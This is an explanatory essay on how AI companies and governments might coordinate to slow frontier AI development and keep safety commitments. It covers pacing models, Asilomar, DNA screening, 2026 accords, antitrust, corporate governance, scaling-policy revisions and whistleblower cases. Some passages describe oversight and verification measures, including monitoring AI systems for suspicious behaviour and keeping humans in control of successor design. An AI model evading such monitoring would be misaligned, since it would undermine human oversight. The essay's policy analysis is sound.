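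On the model's pacing path, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with the threshold. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it loses too much by waiting, so it races forever. An agreement is therefore easier to start early.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company can hide its progress for a fixed time. A company that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps the extra profit from that lead even after the rival starts racing too.

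In the example above, at a hazard of 0.06, pacing is stable only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about a year. At 0.10 the limit is nearly six years, because the danger discourages cheating. At 0.15 or more, secrecy makes no difference, since each company would pace regardless of what its rival did.

Information about rivals makes a race more dangerous in the 2016 model, but it makes pacing easier in the newer model because companies can respond when a rival speeds up. Revealing who is ahead may therefore be harmful without an agreement but helpful once there is one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could reveal internal progress before release.

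The theory simplifies a good deal by assuming that there are only two companies, that both can see the safety threshold, and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. There is no agreed measure of where that threshold lies for AI.

### Experiments on a shared danger

Experiments suggest that uncertainty about the threshold could be a serious problem. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each student in groups of six €40 to keep or contribute over ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of a €120 target, its members could lose all the money they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one did when it was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

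In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a similar game with groups of ten. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. When the necessary amount could be anywhere in a wide range, contributions fell so far that disaster was almost certain. It made little difference whether groups knew how bad the disaster would be.

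These were games about climate change, played for small sums, and nobody could win by finishing first. A real race would probably make cooperation harder. But the results are a reason to write a definite limit into an agreement, even a somewhat arbitrary one, because people may cooperate better to stay within a clear limit than to avoid a vague danger.

### The pause in genetic engineering

Scientists have sometimes held back together without a law requiring it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers appear to have observed the pause.

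In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

The next year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules enforceable by making them a condition of its research grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost some of his federal funding and had to resign as head of his department. The NIH rules did not bind companies that paid for their own research, although many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law that covered private laboratories too.

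The Soviet government was the most dangerous party absent from the conference. Soviet scientists attended, but the conference left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was secretly building a programme to develop them with the new techniques. The treaty banning such weapons came into force in March 1975 without any system of inspections.

The pause in recombinant DNA research had several advantages that a pause in AI would lack. It lasted only about seven months, few people had money at stake, and most of the American researchers depended on the same funder. The danger turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competing scientists can stop briefly, but not that stopping prevented a catastrophe.

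### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have kept up a narrower voluntary agreement for much longer. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check orders for dangerous sequences and who the customers are. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity.

DNA suppliers outside the consortium can avoid the expense and delay of screening, and customers refused by a member can try one of them. The consortium can expel a member that breaks its rules but cannot fine it or stop it from selling DNA. The US government's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. A 2024 federal framework would have required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace it.

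Suppliers that join an agreement may still screen poorly. In *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) report that 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Regular tests of this kind would show which members keep their promises, and a rule for buyers would put pressure on suppliers that never joined.

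A DNA company that screens its orders loses a few sales, but an AI company that slows its development could lose its place in the market. A voluntary agreement to slow AI development would therefore need much stronger enforcement than one to screen DNA orders.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), began with this fear of being overtaken. It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asked the US government to help develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

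The letter first listed 1,171 signatories and later 1,386. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei went further and proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that others can check its promises.
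2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said parts of the second step would need government support because of legal obstacles. He had not supported a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas current models offer plenty to study. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

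Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Their support was encouraging but easy to give, because none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

President Trump was much less receptive. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

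### The antitrust problem

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies can each legally decide on their own to slow down, even after watching what the other does, but a private agreement to delay new products could be illegal.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

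Antitrust law exists for good reason, since an industry can also agree to delay safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle which safety findings companies may share. A limit on the pace of development would be legally safer if a government imposed it, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another. A government could also collect figures from each company so that rivals wouldn't have to exchange plans or prices.

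### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

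The Accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. It mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as an accomplishment and praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

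Although its layers of auditing do not slow anyone down, the Accord could still be useful. If all six companies let outside evaluators in, each could learn whether the others were keeping a later agreement.

### Talks between the United States and China

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After a summit in Washington that month, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November.

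The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details.

The channel apparently did not exist yet on 11 November, when The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described it as something a coming dialogue in Shenzhen would create, along with a way to share testing methods.

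Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

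Opinions differ on how much these talks achieved. Prescott writes that the September summit may be remembered as a fatal blunder because both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026). Some experts in Wu's report considered even small steps important because working groups could stop problems from escalating. A hotline can also come long before any limits, as it did when Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting long-range missiles.

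| Step in 2026 | Who agreed | What they undertook | Announced penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Individual employees | Nothing; they asked the US government for help | None |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic, for the first step only | To give embedded evaluators continuing access | None |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | To adopt four layers of controls and auditing | None |
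| Incident channel, September | The United States and China | To create a way to communicate about AI incidents | None |
| Shenzhen summit, November | Trump and Xi | To set minimum guardrails and keep humans involved in major military decisions | None |

None of these steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The only legally binding restrictions applied to one side. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent.

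### Self-interest and market power

Karpf's objection to Amodei's proposals is that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This objection is even stronger against an agreement among all the leading companies, because such an agreement could lock in their lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

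A company can profit from an agreement that also makes the public safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies gain from pacing when the hazard is high enough, because they avoid a disaster. Companies in an ordinary cartel gain because customers pay more or get less. A real agreement could both prevent a disaster and hurt customers, so its terms matter more than its proposers' motives.

Some terms would make what the critics fear less likely. An agreement could limit only the most capable models and leave smaller companies free to catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies could still compete on price, reliability and safety. A public body could set the limit and lift it when the evidence improved. If the leading companies supported a slowdown only on terms that kept newcomers out, that would be good evidence for the critics' view.

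### The fear of losing ground to China

Others worry that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Bessent argues that American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already used in cyberattacks. If American companies slowed down alone, the world might be little safer, and the United States could lose influence over how others use AI.

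Amodei replies that coordinated pacing could allow more time without giving up the American lead. Bessent's own view that China is probably many years behind in building its own advanced chips gives this some support, since a country with a long lead can use part of it to work on safety. But a lead in chips may not mean an equal lead in AI, particularly if developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power. The AI Futures Project assumes in its scenario that a rival would need only about a year to catch up, which would leave little time for safety work.

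A lasting agreement would also have to offer China something. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress unless it agrees to a mutual deal. Chip restrictions could be that threat, but they give China a reason to cooperate only if it believes an agreement would ease them. A treaty could make chip access a benefit of membership, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

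Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A country that saw a rival making a dangerous bid for dominance in AI could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage might discourage both countries from racing, but it could also start a war if one misread the other's actions.

### What verification would require

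Inspectors would need to know where the most advanced chips are, what the largest data centres are doing with them, and how capable the unreleased models have become. The chips are the easiest of these to track, but they can change hands secretly, and a company can rent computing power in another country. Because training keeps getting more efficient, inspectors would also have to examine models and research.

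Embedded evaluators could do this within one country if they used the same tests at every company and reported to a public body. It is much harder between rival countries, because an inspector who can check a model's capabilities may also learn how to copy it. Inspectors could run agreed tests on the host's own computers and take away only the scores.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a gate can count objects as large as missiles, but they would miss a copy of an AI model sent out over a network.

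In Fudenberg and Koh's model, inspections can take time to catch a breach, as long as they reveal it before the cheater's hidden lead becomes worth more than the agreement. If the lead takes a year to become that valuable, a check every six months may be enough, but an annual report that arrives three months late would not be.

False alarms could also end an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's past progress perfectly, and in one version of the agreement, any breach makes both race forever. Suppose inspectors check each of two countries every month, and each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 percent. A treaty that ended at the first alarm would probably collapse even if both countries obeyed it. The first response should therefore be a second inspection,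 with a short deadline so that a real cheater could not use the delay to build a lead. The US and China could request one through their incident channel.

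## Making a company keep its safety commitments

An agreement to slow down works only if each company is willing to keep it when breaking it would be profitable. The same is true of a promise a company makes on its own. In the running example, the company gains $100 million by launching now instead of waiting a year, so it will keep a promise to wait only if breaking it would cost more than that. If a rival launches during the year, the cost has to exceed $1.1 billion. If outsiders would notice only one breach in four, the penalty for each breach they notice has to be four times as large.

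Five devices can raise that cost, or give the decision to somebody with less money at stake.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit charter | Larger shareholders, in court | The board and a majority of shareholders' votes |
| Non-profit or trust with power over the board | The non-profit or trust, by replacing directors; for a charity, also the state attorney general | Whoever the charter or trust agreement names |
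| Published safety policy | Mostly the company itself; in California, also the attorney general | The company |
| Protected whistleblowing | Employees and regulators, in court | Legislators; the company, for its internal rules |
| Terms agreed with investors | The company and the investors | The same parties, if they all agree |

### What a public-benefit charter requires

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the public purpose stated in the company's charter and the interests of other people. Anthropic's purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

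This allows directors to put safety first but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. People harmed by the company's products cannot sue on this ground. Courts also accept almost any balance struck by informed directors with no personal interest in the decision. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, the board can remove the public purpose with a simple majority of shareholder votes.

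### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff.

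When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had investigated the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their consent. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can order the company to halt a model's release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

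These conditions are stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, and a public official can enforce them. But the Foundation is a large shareholder as well as a supervisor. With its original 26% stake, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have given away if the company's value fell by $100 billion. Nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board at first, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

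### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no parent charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust also receives advance notice of some important actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object.

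The seven founders control most other shareholder votes through their own special share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, this share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date.

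It is less clear what happens if the founders and the trust disagree. An older forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. In October 2026, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a strong check on outside investors and a much weaker one on the people who run the company.

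| | OpenAI, terms of October 2025 | Anthropic, prospectus of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects all directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders have the most say over the rest |
| Financial stake of the supervising body | About 26 percent at first | None |
| Safety oversight | A Foundation committee that can halt a release | A board committee on safety and risk |
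| Public enforcement | Attorneys general hold OpenAI to its conditions | No comparable agreement with a state |
| Main weakness | The Foundation gains when the company's value rises | Founders and employees can overrule the trust |

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official as members of the committee. It also notes an exemption that let Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The comparison may change when OpenAI sells shares to the public. OpenAI confidentially submitted its first paperwork in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

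### Terms agreed with investors

A company can limit investors' influence before it takes their money. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic gave its business partners, including Amazon and Google, shares that normally carry no votes. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns shows how such terms can be undone. Only the company and its investors were parties to them, and when OpenAI needed far more capital, new investors asked for better terms. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could have cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI removed the cap in the reorganisation. An investment term is therefore most reliable when the company doesn't expect to need more money, or when someone outside the deal has to approve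 any change.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A published safety policy can be much more specific than a charter. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year.

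| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set safety levels and promised a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Matched specific capability thresholds with required safeguards, but allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protection |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two and added one for biological and similar weapons |
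| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise to hold back unsafe models; added regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revised the policy four more times |

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a clear rule for release. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found them sufficient. In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as needing that standard. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a skilled insider from stealing data. But if a company changes a standard just before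 having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one.

Version 3.0 went further. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the main change as Anthropic no longer committing to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already released one. Many outsiders considered this a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

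An Anthropic employee defended the change in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that people could easily have thought the company was unable to back out of its commitments.

Both sides have a point. The earlier text did allow a retreat, but the promise was valuable mainly because people believed Anthropic would keep it under pressure. A promise that lapses when rivals behave badly gives no protection in a race, which is when it matters most. However, Version 3.0 replaced a weak rule for stopping with stronger disclosure practices, and outsiders have already learned something useful from the new risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. By comparing the public and private versions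 of the August report, METR concluded that the report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

### Meeting the acceleration threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the two ways to meet it. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks is not close. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. AI would plausibly have to account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend would have to look likely to accelerate further.

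Zinner traces how the announcement changed over three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. On 9 November it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The last two statements are compatible because the one on 9 November was about a single model, while the one on 10 November was about the company's expected rate of progress.

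Acting on expectations is sensible, because a company that waited for benchmark scores would always detect acceleration late, after the research that caused it. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner could not find a separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a matter of opinion since the summer, when most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not yet.

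Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, strengthen its security research and test more systematically whether its models are safe. Zinner notes that the policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, in the 2 November filing, the company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to keep humans in control.

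Anthropic announced the change in a prospectus, which may be as important as the policy itself. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to disclose the change. Securities law can require a company to tell investors about a danger, but it does not require the company to reduce that danger.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise, but they can lose their jobs or shares for saying so. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

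In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and said that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

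*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

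OpenAI replied that an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give further details.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and the rule itself could be too strict. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

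California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator such as METR. Companies could partly fill this gap by agreeing in writing what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting somebody outside management settle disputes before anyone is dismissed. Without such rules, cautious employees will tell evaluators less, whatever the truth about these three dismissals.

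### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether 16 companies kept eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

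OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score for that was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The study counted only what companies had made public, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it. But a promise that nobody can check gives outsiders little protection, even if the company keeps it.

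A precise promise can also fail if nobody can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. If OpenAI had regularly published how much compute the team received, outsiders would have learned of the shortfall much sooner.

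### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that market pressure, which can undermine good practice, could also help enforce it. Amodei argues that other companies adopt published safety methods, and that good practices attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

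The spread of safety policies fits this argument. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. But governments were also pressing for these policies, and Britain had asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. The companies may have been copying Anthropic, satisfying governments or both, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

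Evidence on hiring is weaker. Amodei has seen thousands of candidates, but he runs Anthropic, which benefits from the claim that recruits care about safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates may praise a safety practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, so its rivals could overestimate how much recruits care. A better test would compare what candidates say with the offers they accept, including offers from companies that pay more but have weaker safety practices.

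Companies can copy a rival's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had reserved a similar right the year before. If each company may lower its standards when another does, one careless developer can lead the rest to lower theirs.

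Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals race faster. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can have some influence without leading, which weakens the case for being first.

Whether the race to the top is worthwhile depends on how these two effects compare. Suppose, with invented figures, that good practices spread from the leader and make the industry's next big advance 15 percent less dangerous, and that each further year of safety research would remove 20 percent of the danger. If the leader brings the advance forward by six months, the danger is about 5 percent lower than it would have been without the leader. If it brings the advance forward by a year, the danger is about 6 percent higher. The two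 effects cancel out at nearly nine months.

The public record supports the limited claim that companies copy one another's policies and publications. It does not establish that this copying has reduced danger by more than faster competition has increased it, and nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread safety practices without speeding up competition could publish its safety methods and hold back stronger models, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos.

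### A checklist for judging a commitment

1. What event triggers the commitment, and what must the company then do? OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, but left OpenAI to decide when that had happened. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is more specific, though it leads to closer monitoring rather than a pause.
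2. Can somebody outside the company check whether the trigger has been met and the promise kept? The check is stronger if the company cannot choose the evaluator, redact the findings or punish staff for answering questions.
3. Would a breach cost more than it gains? For the company in the running example, a $1 million fine under SB 53 is a hundredth of what it would gain by launching early. Losing key staff, a large customer or permission to release the model could cost it far more.
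4. Who may rewrite the commitment, and how quickly? Under SB 53 a company can change its own safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A commitment is much harder to abandon if an outside body must agree to the change, or if the change takes effect only after the next model's release.
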